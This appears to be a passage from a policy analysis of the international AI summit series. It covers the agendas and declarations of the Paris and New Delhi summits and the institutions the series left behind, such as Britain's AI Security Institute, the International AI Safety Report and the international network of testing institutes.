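The first argument for the wide agenda is that the narrower one had left some countries out. Bouverot pointed out that countries without a testing institute could not follow the testing, let alone take part. A government with no frontier developer and no part in the testing discussions had little reason to keep sending ministers to the summits. A narrow agenda also did not guarantee that the series would last, because it depended on Washington continuing to worry about the same dangers, and one election was enough to change that.

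Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, made a more modest defence. She told Axios that the right people had come to Paris and were having useful conversations about safety and responsibility, even if the official results did not amount to much.

### What Paris produced

The results favour neither side completely.

| Workstream | Main result |
|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Current AI, a new platform with $400 million |
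| Future of work | A planned network of observatories on AI and jobs |
| Innovation and culture | A charter on culture and innovation |
| Trust in AI | One paragraph of the statement, with no new commitment on frontier risks |
| Global governance | Renewed support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel |

The environmental work cut across these themes and was among the summit's most concrete. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union launched a coalition for sustainable AI with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The International Energy Agency announced an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity use. A summit that repeated Bletchley's agenda would probably not have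 produced either initiative.

But the wide agenda delivered less than its defenders had hoped. Critics of Bletchley had wanted governments to address present-day harms such as disinformation. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders welcomed the declaration's reference to information integrity but found no concrete measures behind it. Ó hÉigeartaigh, from the other camp, also thought discussion of current harms was muted.

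Business gained most from the change. Although the formal agenda had widened, most of the attention went to investment. In Stanford HAI's interview *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Rob Reich, a Stanford scholar who took part in the summit week, described a shift from risk and safety to opportunity and "national self-interest". Alanoca and Okolo, who are more sympathetic to the wide agenda, reach a similar view in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026). They argue that the summits never put solidarity or societal impact at the centre, and that Paris moved from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions.

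Advocates of a narrow agenda are right about the official programme but overstate the loss when they describe the forum as gone. An international association for safe and ethical AI held its first conference in the same week, and staff from national safety institutes also met. Knott asked in *Paris AI Summit summary* how the content of such events could get into the agreements that leaders sign, which did not happen in Paris. Researchers could still meet and compare results, but ministers no longer used the summit to extract promises about frontier risks, as they had in Seoul.

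The wide agenda need not have had this effect. Korea had widened the agenda and still put safety first, and France could have done the same through its trust workstream. Velasco and colleagues proposed something similar before the summit, with one track on advanced AI for the leading countries and companies and another on public benefits, shaped by the host. Ó hÉigeartaigh now rejects such combinations because he expects them to produce weak results on every subject. He would move frontier security into separate talks, where a narrower focus might make American support easier to win. His proposal is plausible for technical testing, but it would leave most of the world's governments with no part in decisions about systems their citizens will use.

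### Catalyst, facilitator or neither

France acted as a facilitator when it redirected the summit series, since that role includes changing what a meeting is about. It was not the series' catalyst, because the meetings, the invitations and the expectation that leaders would attend all existed before it took over. France has a better claim to be the catalyst for the coalition on sustainable AI, which was new and attracted followers. But it led the coalition jointly with two UN bodies, and some of the partners may already have been working on the problem.

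As a facilitator, France clearly changed the priorities, far more than Korea had. It also got China, India, the EU and several African governments to accept them in a single text, and apparently kept references to the environment and the United Nations despite American objections. But almost any government could sign that text, and nearly half the signatories were France's EU partners.

France still deserves the grade "achieved", because parties with real differences accepted an agenda that it had chosen. If only the Europeans had signed, the grade would have been "attempted". If nobody had accepted the new agenda, France would have been neither a catalyst nor a successful facilitator. The American and British refusals to sign brought it closer to that result than one would think from the 58 signatures.

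## Widening the membership: India and the New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, a year after co-chairing the one in Paris. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the French statement, so India had to decide how much to ask of governments that disagreed about whether AI needs international rules. It asked for very little, and 90 countries signed, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia.

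### A small group or a large one

Governments at AI summits choose whether to sign a text rather than vote on it, so a host that wants every signature has to remove whatever the least willing participant objects to. Each additional government may object to something else, leaving less of the text. This had already happened at Bletchley, where 28 countries endorsed a general declaration but only ten, with the EU, joined the plan for testing models.

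Small groups have drawbacks too. The testing plan left out India, Brazil and Nigeria, and governments that did not help write a rule have less reason to follow it. A small group may also lack the countries that matter most. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a commentary published during the New Delhi summit, calls any global agreement without the United States and China a "non-starter".

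The same commentary predicted that the New Delhi summit would produce no meaningful agreement on governance because it had too many participants and agendas. It recommended working out solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings, such as those of the scientists behind the international report on AI risks, and bringing them to large summits later. Washington and Beijing would still have to accept the result, but they might find it easier to adopt a method that others had already tried than to negotiate a new one in a week.

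A host can also combine the two, roughly as India did, with a broad declaration that everyone can sign and separate projects for governments willing to do more.

### India's agenda

India organised the summit around three themes, People, Planet and Progress, which it called *sutras*, and seven working groups, which it called *chakras*. The groups dealt with skills and jobs, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, energy efficiency and resilience, access to resources such as computing power and data, and economic development. Eight days before the opening, the government said in the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that over 100 countries had engaged with the groups. It did not define "engaged", which could mean anything from commenting on a draft to helping write one.

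The New Delhi summit was the first in the series held in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Prime Minister Narendra Modi told the other leaders that these countries' priorities should be at the centre of AI governance (PMIndia, *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) explain why in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India. Earlier summits had mostly dealt with how to develop the most capable models safely. Most countries will never build such a model, and they have more use for discussions about who controls computing power and whether AI works in their languages, clinics and schools.

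It is a good argument for a different agenda, but it doesn't mean India speaks for everyone who might benefit. India's interests are rather different from those of Bhutan and the Gambia, which both signed the declaration. India has its own AI companies and aims to have 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train and run AI models, by the end of 2026. Chatham House also describes the summit as a way to win business for an Indian technology sector that automation could threaten.

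### How large the summit was

The official figures come from the closing press conference on 20 February, where the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, and the foreign ministry's spokesman, Randhir Jaiswal, listed the results. News On AIR, from India's public radio service, reported them in *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026). Other totals have circulated, for instance in Singh and colleagues' collection and in The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

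| Measure | Official figure | Who gave it | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries represented | 100 | Jaiswal | About 118 (The Week) |
| World leaders | 20 | Jaiswal | 22 (Singh and colleagues) |
| Delegations led by ministers | 45 | Jaiswal | – |
| Visitors | More than 500,000 | Vaishnaw | About 600,000 (Singh and colleagues) |
| Pledges for infrastructure | Over $250 billion | Vaishnaw | Over $200 billion for AI in general (Singh and colleagues) |
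| Venture capital pledges | About $20 billion | Vaishnaw | – |

The visitor numbers mostly measure a public exhibition, so comparing them with the roughly 150 people who attended Bletchley would be misleading. The investment figures are promises, and a large part of them comes from two Indian conglomerates, Reliance ($110 billion over seven years) and Adani ($100 billion by 2035). These pledges may be very good for Indian data centres, but they are weak evidence about India's diplomacy.

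The number of leaders is better evidence, because leaders have little spare time and none of them had to come. The leaders of Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka were among those who attended. A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* said Chinese participation was "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

### What the governments signed

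On 21 February the Indian government announced 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration, which Vaishnaw said came from 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, according to The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), whose headline figure includes the two organisations. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

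The declaration has a section for each working group. In most sections, the signatories agree that something is desirable, such as affordable access to AI, and then "take note" of an initiative that the working group produced. In diplomatic language, to take note of an initiative is to acknowledge that it exists without approving it or promising to join. The signatories take note six times, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages.

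The leaders settled almost none of the wording. EU governments received a revised draft on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met, and the version in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is nearly identical to the final one. Any hard bargaining over the text had therefore finished by then. Modi's proposals to the leaders' session included a trusted global framework for data and transparent "glass box" safety rules, but the declaration contains neither.

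Far fewer governments joined the initiatives that the declaration mentions. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to AI resources, had the backing of 25 countries and international organisations, according to Singh and colleagues. Other initiatives had similar numbers, including 23 countries for principles on retraining workers and 19 for a network of scientific institutions. So about a quarter of the signatories did more than take note of the initiative on any one subject, and the size of these smaller groups is a better measure of support for India's ideas than the declaration's 92 signatories.

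### Severe risks, compared with Bletchley

The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. The working group had been called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI", as it already was in the draft of 10 February.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome mentioned | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | None |
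| Systems of special concern | Frontier AI | None |
| Specific dangers | Cyberattacks, biotechnology, disinformation, loss of control | None; "potential security aspects" in general |
| What developers should do | Bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | "Industry-led voluntary measures" |
| What governments should do | Study the risks together and base national policies on them | Adopt "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation" |

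Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey also signed in New Delhi. These 26 countries did not withdraw what they had said in 2023, and a government can sign a text about something else while still believing that AI might cause a catastrophe. But their common position on severe risks is still the one in the UK government's Bletchley text, written when models were much weaker.

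Singh and colleagues see the new wording more favourably, as broadening the earlier focus on safety to include security. This is hard to reconcile with the New Delhi text, which doesn't mention cybersecurity or biotechnology, two security problems that the Bletchley Declaration had already covered.

People in New Delhi discussed severe risks but, as in Paris, the discussion was separate from the text that governments signed. Ministers and AI safety experts took part in a series of sessions on international safety coordination. In the last session, they discussed how developing countries could shape safety standards together instead of accepting those set by others (Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026)).

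### "We totally reject global governance of AI"

The best-known sentence of the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," came from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The official transcript, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), records him saying it and adding that the administration had said so many times. Secondary accounts have credited the sentence to various American officials, perhaps because Kratsios brought colleagues with him. *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (White House, 2026) lists Jacob Helberg from the State Department, William Kimmitt from the Commerce Department and the ambassador, Sergio Gor.

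He spoke on Friday 20 February, before the declaration came out, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). By the next day the United States had endorsed it.

This is not much of a contradiction. Kratsios objected to international bureaucracies, centralised control and agreements that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He accepted that governments need rules to earn the public's trust, provided each country makes its own. The New Delhi Declaration creates no bureaucracy, and its preamble contains a promise to respect national sovereignty. It is arguably the kind of symbolic agreement he had just criticised, but it would not oblige the United States to do anything.

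The American delegation also agreed with India on a good deal. Kratsios, like his hosts, thought that developing countries were falling behind in using AI because they lacked money and technical skills. He proposed that they buy American technology, and announced new financing programmes for importers and a "Tech Prosperity Corps" of Peace Corps volunteers who would help them use the systems.

Nawar argues that Washington could accept the New Delhi text because it remained voluntary. But the Paris statement was not binding either, so particular passages must explain the difference. France had reportedly kept references to the environment and the United Nations against American wishes. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention the United Nations, and it refers to AI's growing use of energy and natural resources only as a reason to build more efficient systems. India therefore avoided most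 of what may have kept the United States from signing in Paris, whether or not Washington had repeated its objections.

Relations between India and the United States had also improved. Around the time of the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and supply chains whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described this as a significant thaw after the two countries' quarrel over Indian purchases of Russian oil. The United States may have signed the declaration partly as a courtesy to a new partner. If so, India's wider foreign policy deserves more of the credit than its handling of the summit.

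Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain. It had refused to sign the Paris statement, saying it was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The New Delhi Declaration contains even less on governance and only general remarks on security, so by the same standard Britain should have refused again. It may not have wanted to offend India, but its change of mind also makes it more likely that the American position influenced its decision in Paris.

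### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February. Thirteen companies made two voluntary promises, which IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) describes:

- **Data on use.** The companies will publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
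- **Testing in more languages.** They will work with governments and local organisations on datasets and tests for languages and cultures that existing evaluations neglect. Each company can choose its own methods.

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names eleven of the thirteen. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The other four, BharatGen, Gnani.ai, Sarvam and Soket, are Indian.

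Fortune's description of the promises as "a pair of safety commitments" is generous, because they do not deal with dangerous capabilities and include nothing like the Seoul promise to stop developing a model if its risks could not be controlled. The announcement also gave no date by which anyone could check whether a company had published its data.

The company pledges could still be useful. Only the companies can see how hundreds of millions of people use their systems, and without their data economists would have to guess from surveys. Better tests in Hindi or Swahili might also reveal failures that testers working in English would miss. The request for these tests was India's most distinctive contribution to the pledges, because India had the languages and the domestic developers to make it credible. Companies such as Google and OpenAI could easily agree to it, since they would want their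 products to work well in India anyway.

### The criticisms

Critics objected to who dominated the summit as well as to what it agreed. Alanoca and Okolo report that organisers kept civil society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when heads of large technology companies were present. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, made this complaint on a panel that the organisers had scheduled in a distant room as the last session of the last day. Alanoca and Okolo say it was the summit's only all-women panel. Nelson also pointed out that the summit's dates clashed with the start of Ramadan and Chinese New Year.

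She credited India with holding the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only, but attending did not give people a part in the negotiations. Organisers at Bletchley and Paris had limited influence mostly by limiting the guest list. Almost anyone could attend in New Delhi, but ministers and chief executives still dominated the main stage.

A second complaint concerns the deals announced at the summit. *India's AI Summit*, by the Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group opposed to monopolies, calls them "sovereign washing": agreements that governments present as building national capability but that let large technology firms capture most of the value. The group also notes that the summit gave little attention to market concentration, which France had made one of its six priorities. This neglect matters more for poorer countries than for India, which can at least make foreign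 suppliers compete with its own conglomerates.

Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* summarises Marília Maciel's criticism of the summit. She found the declaration so cautious that it retreated from even modest collective ambition. She also thought that India had launched too many new charters and platforms in a crowded field, while largely ignoring the UN's work on AI. The last point is awkward for a host that claimed to speak for the Global South, because the UN is the one organisation in which all those countries have a seat. Leaving the UN out probably made it easier to get the United States to sign, but it disadvantaged the countries with the least influence elsewhere.

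### The countries India brought in

The list of newcomers is the best argument for India's approach. Thirty-four of the 90 countries had signed none of the main governmental texts from Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. Ten are in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Colombia, Peru and Bolivia, and eight are in Africa, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Tanzania. Five are India's South Asian neighbours Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka. Russia and Iran also signed for the first time, and they signed the same text as Ukraine and Israel.

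Some of the newcomers may have attended the Paris summit without signing, since France had invited ninety countries. Still, no previous host had come close to this number from outside Europe. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told NBC News that it was good for the world not to see AI only as a race between the United States and China, and that India was rejecting this view most confidently (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*).

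The absences receive less attention. Nigeria had signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris but did not sign in New Delhi. South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay, Djibouti and the African Union Commission had signed in Paris but also did not sign in New Delhi. Their reasons are not known, and administrative delay is as likely as a political objection. But without Nigeria, South Africa or the African Union, India's claim to speak for the Global South is weakest in Africa.

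### India as facilitator

India continued a change that France had begun, since access to AI was already the first priority in the Paris statement. India went further by making the use of AI the subject of the whole summit and removing what remained on safety. Singh and colleagues think this new direction will be difficult to reverse, but that seems premature given how easily France and India each changed the direction they inherited.

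India also regained the signatures of the United States and Britain, which France had lost, and kept China's. But there is no sign that any of the three gave anything up to sign, and India left out or softened most of what they might have resisted. India therefore did little to reconcile opposing positions. France had at least kept some of its priorities despite American objections.

India nevertheless earns the grade "achieved", though by a smaller margin than France. It made development the summit's main subject, brought in 34 countries that had not signed anything before, and persuaded smaller groups of governments to join specific projects. If the grade depended only on the American and Chinese signatures, "attempted" would be fairer.

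To show that they form a coalition, these countries would have to act together in a way that requires some sacrifice. The Cairns Group's Latin American members did so when they held up the Montreal trade talks in 1988. India's group would provide comparable evidence if governments contributed money or computing power to the charter, or if countries bought AI systems jointly to get better terms from suppliers. The evidence would be stronger if members other than India took the lead, as the Netherlands, Ghana and others did on the responsibility to protect when Canada lost interest.

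The next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, will be a good test of whether India has helped to build a coalition, because India will not control the agenda. African, Asian and Latin American governments might arrive with a common demand, such as requiring companies to test the safety of their models in local languages before releasing them. If they kept to that demand after the United States or a large developer objected, India would have succeeded.

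## Building institutions that outlast a summit

A coalition tends to fade between meetings unless a manager keeps its work going. The AI summits have left behind a British testing institute, a scientific report, a network of national institutes, a fund launched in Paris and several charters from New Delhi. A host's management is better judged by who was still funding each body in late 2026 and what its staff had recently produced than by the impressive announcement that launched it.

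### The British institute

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 as a permanent successor to its AI taskforce. The institute tests advanced models, studies their risks and advises ministers. It can't demand a model from a company or block a release. Ritchie and colleagues describe how Britain set it up to monitor risks while choosing not to regulate frontier AI development.

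Sunak lost power eight months later, which could easily have ended a project so closely associated with him, but Keir Starmer's Labour government kept the institute. In February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The new name suited the mood in Washington, though British officials had treated national security as a central part of the subject since Bletchley. In practice the institute's staff have kept a fairly broad view of the subject, and have since published a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people.

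Labour also settled the institute's funding until 2030. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the spending review of June 2025 gave it £240 million. DSIT (2025), the science department to which the institute belongs, later divided this into £60 million a year for four years, slightly less than the £66 million planned for 2025/26. Mint's column *AI oversight* calls the institute the best-funded agency of its kind in the world and says its American equivalent gets $10 million a year. The column cites the £240 million and the £66 million side by side, but the larger figure is the total for the years after 2025/26, not a separate fund.

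The department intended the £60 million to "maintain current operations", so the institute would have had to test stronger models each year while inflation reduced the value of its budget. In October 2026 Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July, promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If his government spreads this over the same four years, the planned budget will rise by half. Even without the extra money, running the institute for a year costs more than twice as much as the Bletchley summit did.

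The institute has also coped with losing some of the people who built it. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stepped back in September 2026 for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An interim director ran the institute in December 2025, and by November 2026 it had two directors. One of them, Henry de Zoete, had helped write the memo by Velasco and colleagues on the future of the summits.

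The institute recently compared the hacking skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Other governments that have no testers of their own can use this research to estimate how long they have before a dangerous capability becomes freely available.

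At home, the institute still has the prime minister's attention three years after the summit, which few bodies created by summits can count on. On 30 November 2026 Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

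The institute still depends on American companies, and through them on the American government. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, but had then reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the restriction as a request, whereas LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls it a ban. The restriction led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The reversal came after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister.

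Both accounts rely on the Telegraph's reporting, so the details may be wrong. If they are right, a friendly government interrupted the institute's most valuable work by asking a few companies to stop cooperating, and Britain could not force them to resume. Ritchie and colleagues had already observed that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry. Narayan's success shows that British ministers can at least get a hearing in Washington, which is more than most governments in their position could expect.

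The institute counts towards Britain's record as an international manager only if it matters abroad. Many countries built similar institutes, although the United States might well have done so without the British example. The institute contributes more directly to that record by helping to run two international projects, the scientific report and the network of institutes.

### The International AI Safety Report

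Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the scientific report that governments had backed at Bletchley. His team published an interim version in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second full edition followed in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. Between the full editions, the team published two shorter updates because AI was changing too quickly for an annual report to stay current.

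The summits gave the International AI Safety Report its deadlines, but none of the later hosts had to organise it. Korea, France and India could therefore change their own summit agendas without affecting the next edition. France left existential risk out of its summit altogether, but Bengio's team still published a long report on severe risks two weeks before the summit opened. Few other products of the Bletchley summit were protected from changes in the agenda in this way.

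Britain pays for the secretariat, which is part of the AI Security Institute and works with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The report has no separate line in the department's research plans, so its cost is presumably included in a larger budget. Other governments contribute mainly by nominating experts to an advisory panel.

The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That process is slow and can weaken the wording, though delegates find it awkward to deny a sentence they have approved. Bengio's writers can work faster and be blunter, but no government has approved their findings.

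The 2026 edition covers much more than the catastrophic risks that dominated Bletchley. According to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article on its presentation at Daystar University in Kenya, the report divides risks into deliberate misuse, malfunctions and the wider effects of large-scale use. As an example of the last, it cites early clinical evidence that professionals who rely heavily on AI can lose some of their skills. It also reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but fewer than one person in ten does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This broader coverage could make the report useful to a Kenyan official who found the Bletchley agenda remote.

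Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration includes a request for governments to respond to the report's findings. Chatham House noted in February 2026 that the United States did not back the report, but it still argues that bodies led by scientists can make a subject somewhat less political and build trust between rival countries. The American decision suggests this has limits, because a government can reject a careful scientific summary for political reasons. However, the report was still published, which could not have happened if every major government had held a veto.

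Having a named chair helped protect the report. Bengio is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and a host that quietly dropped the report would have had to explain itself to him and to the press. But relying on him also makes the report vulnerable, because his time is limited and he now also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI. The first edition under another chair will test whether the report can last without him.

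### The network of institutes

In the Seoul Statement of Intent, leaders had only hoped that their safety institutes would form a network. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, made the plan concrete on the first day of the Seoul summit by announcing that her department would launch such a network and bring its members together in San Francisco.

They met there in November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which chaired the network. Germany and Italy had signed the statement in Seoul but took part only through the EU. Kenya, the only African member, had not been at the leaders' session. China and India did not join, so the network lacked one of the two great powers and one of the four summit hosts.

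The Trump administration disliked the word "safety", and in June 2025 it renamed the American AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network of AI safety institutes, which the United States chaired, met again in San Diego in December 2025 with CAISI as host. It could easily have broken up after the renaming, since its chair no longer had an institute with "safety" in its name.

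At that meeting they also renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became Network Coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. A simpler explanation is that the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names, and that the Americans would find it easier to stay in a network about measurement.

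The members then divided the work. In February 2026 they published a list of points of agreement and open questions (the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). In July they met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, as they completed their first joint guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

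The guide deals with a practical problem. Suppose the Japanese and Canadian institutes both test whether a model can find flaws in software. If one allows the model ten attempts and the other allows it only one, they will get different scores from the same model, and neither government will know which to believe. As the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains, the guide therefore covers four stages:

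- Testers decide what they want to find out and choose suitable benchmarks.
- They make results comparable by paying attention to the model's settings and to how they score its answers.
- They refine their methods until the model performs as well as the purpose of the test requires, since a badly prompted model can seem safer than it is.
- They keep proper logs and look for errors in the test itself.

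Three members also published papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete AI system as customers would use it, not only the model inside. Canada's argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding details that might help someone make a weapon. The French institute advised testers who are short of time and computing power to begin by asking which decision their results will inform, and to try tests that need little of either before more demanding ones.

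This work is useful but modest for twenty months. The leaders in Seoul had hoped for compatible testing methods and shared information about particular models. The guide only begins to address the first aim. It covers automated tests of language models, whereas the UN panel concluded in September 2026 that the main difficulty was moving from models to agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The network plans to give agents particular attention next.

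### Who managed the network?

A great power, the United States, convened the network's first meeting, which complicates any argument that middle powers built it. Geoff Raby, the former Australian ambassador, would recognise the pattern. The middle powers expressed a hope for the network in Seoul, but the United States decided when it would become an organisation and where it would meet.

American influence has also lasted longer than the American chairmanship. The July 2026 guide builds on existing publications, the most important of which is American. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses the US institute, wrote that the consensus emerging from San Diego reflected many of the institute's own efforts. It added that the institute would use the network's discussions, including those at the New Delhi summit, to "advocate for U.S. interests". A week later, at the summit, Michael Kratsios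 rejected global governance of AI. His government evidently saw no conflict between rejecting it and taking part in a technical group whose methods it could influence.

Since December 2025, Britain has had formal responsibility for much of the work of keeping the group together, which is different from deciding what goes into a guide. Britain's title comes from its own announcement, which is weak evidence by itself. But in the following eight months the members together published a joint statement, a guide and three papers, more than in the network's first year, and held another meeting in Asia.

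The United States seems to have been the catalyst for the network as an organisation, and Britain seems to have become its manager. Britain took over when American enthusiasm was at its lowest and a manager was most useful. It is doubtful that the network could survive a complete American withdrawal, because most of the companies whose models it aims to measure are American, and the dispute over Claude Mythos 5.1 showed how quickly the US government can restrict access to those models.

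Britain earns the grade "achieved" as a manager for its institute, the report and the network. It falls short of the top grade because the report and the network still depend heavily on British staff. The United States could claim that the network has outlasted American leadership, but the country is still a member and has hosted two of the main meetings.

Korea's grade is more debatable, but "attempted" is fairer than a higher one. The text that leaders adopted at a summit Korea co-hosted includes the idea of a network, and the network still works, so Korea could literally be said to have left a lasting mandate. By that standard, though, any host could claim credit for whatever its guests agreed to. Korea has its own institute in the network and hosted the other members in Seoul again in 2026, but others chaired the group and now coordinate it. A period of Korean coordination would justify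 a higher grade.

### Current AI and the Global Partnership on AI

Current AI, the $400 million fund for public interest AI that France announced at its summit, had more money behind it than any other body that came out of the summits. Governments, foundations and companies pledged the money, and the founders hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. They wanted to support things that private developers tend to neglect, such as open datasets, tools for smaller languages and ways of holding AI systems to account.

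Current AI's first $400 million was nominally more than the British institute's whole settlement for the four years to 2030, but the two sums are not really comparable. The British money is part of a department's budget, and Parliament can ask what happened to it. Current AI's money was pledged by donors with different purposes, each of whom can pay slowly or attach conditions. The advantage is that the fund doesn't depend on a single government, so one election cannot close it.

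Once Current AI has been running for a while, it should be easy to see how much of the $400 million has arrived, which projects have received it, and whether anyone outside those projects uses the results. The headline pledges don't show any of this. France gets "attempted" as a manager for launching the fund, and it would deserve "achieved" if Current AI's accounts showed a steady flow of money to working projects.

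France helped to build an AI institution before any of the summits took place. In 2018 Emmanuel Macron and Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced plans for an international body of experts on AI. Velasco and colleagues date the Global Partnership on AI from that year, although it formally began in June 2020, with 15 founding members. Its experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data, jobs and innovation. Two centres, in Montreal and Paris, supported them, and the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies, provided the secretariat.

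The Partnership had several things that institutions need, including staff, a technical programme and regular meetings. It even overcame the reluctance of the first Trump administration, which had stayed out because it feared that the group would lead to heavy regulation. The administration joined in 2020, partly to counter China. US official Kratsios explained the decision.

The Partnership lacked the attention of political leaders. When Sunak wanted a meeting on frontier AI in 2023, the Partnership already had many of the right members, though not China, but he started a new series of summits. The Partnership's experts were producing careful studies of many subjects, while public concern had moved to a few very powerful models.

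In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members merged the Partnership with the OECD's work on AI. The combined body kept the name and had 44 member countries. The Partnership gave up much of its independence to an organisation that was already doing similar work, but it gained permanent officials and a budget that does not depend on the enthusiasm of two founders. France and Canada had built something the OECD thought worth absorbing, which is close to the top grade for a manager. That is a better result than any France has yet shown from its own summit, though it came from a different initiative.

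The Partnership shows why survival alone is a poor measure of an institution's success. A body can keep its staff, publish regularly and still have little effect on the decisions it was meant to inform.

### What New Delhi left behind

India's summit produced more new initiatives than the others. Besides the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, the network of scientific institutions and the principles on retraining workers, it launched two collections of shared resources. The Global AI Impact Commons is meant to gather AI projects that have worked in one country so that others can copy them, and the Trusted AI Commons to gather tools and benchmarks for testing.

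A shared collection could be very useful to a small country. A health ministry in Nepal that wanted software to screen X-rays might find a system that already works in Indian clinics, along with its test results and a contact. But somebody would have to check the entries, remove the ones that no longer work and answer questions. The New Delhi Declaration provides no joint budget for these initiatives, so India or whoever volunteers will have to do this work.

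India can afford to keep a good library of projects. Its government already pays for computing power at home, and the library would cost very little by comparison. India also has some experience, having chaired the Global Partnership on AI in 2024, the year of the merger, so its choice to start several new bodies is a little surprising. It may have thought that an organisation tied to the OECD was a poor home for initiatives aimed at the Global South, and many of the countries that signed in New Delhi would probably agree. But each new body needs its own staff and its own reason to meet.

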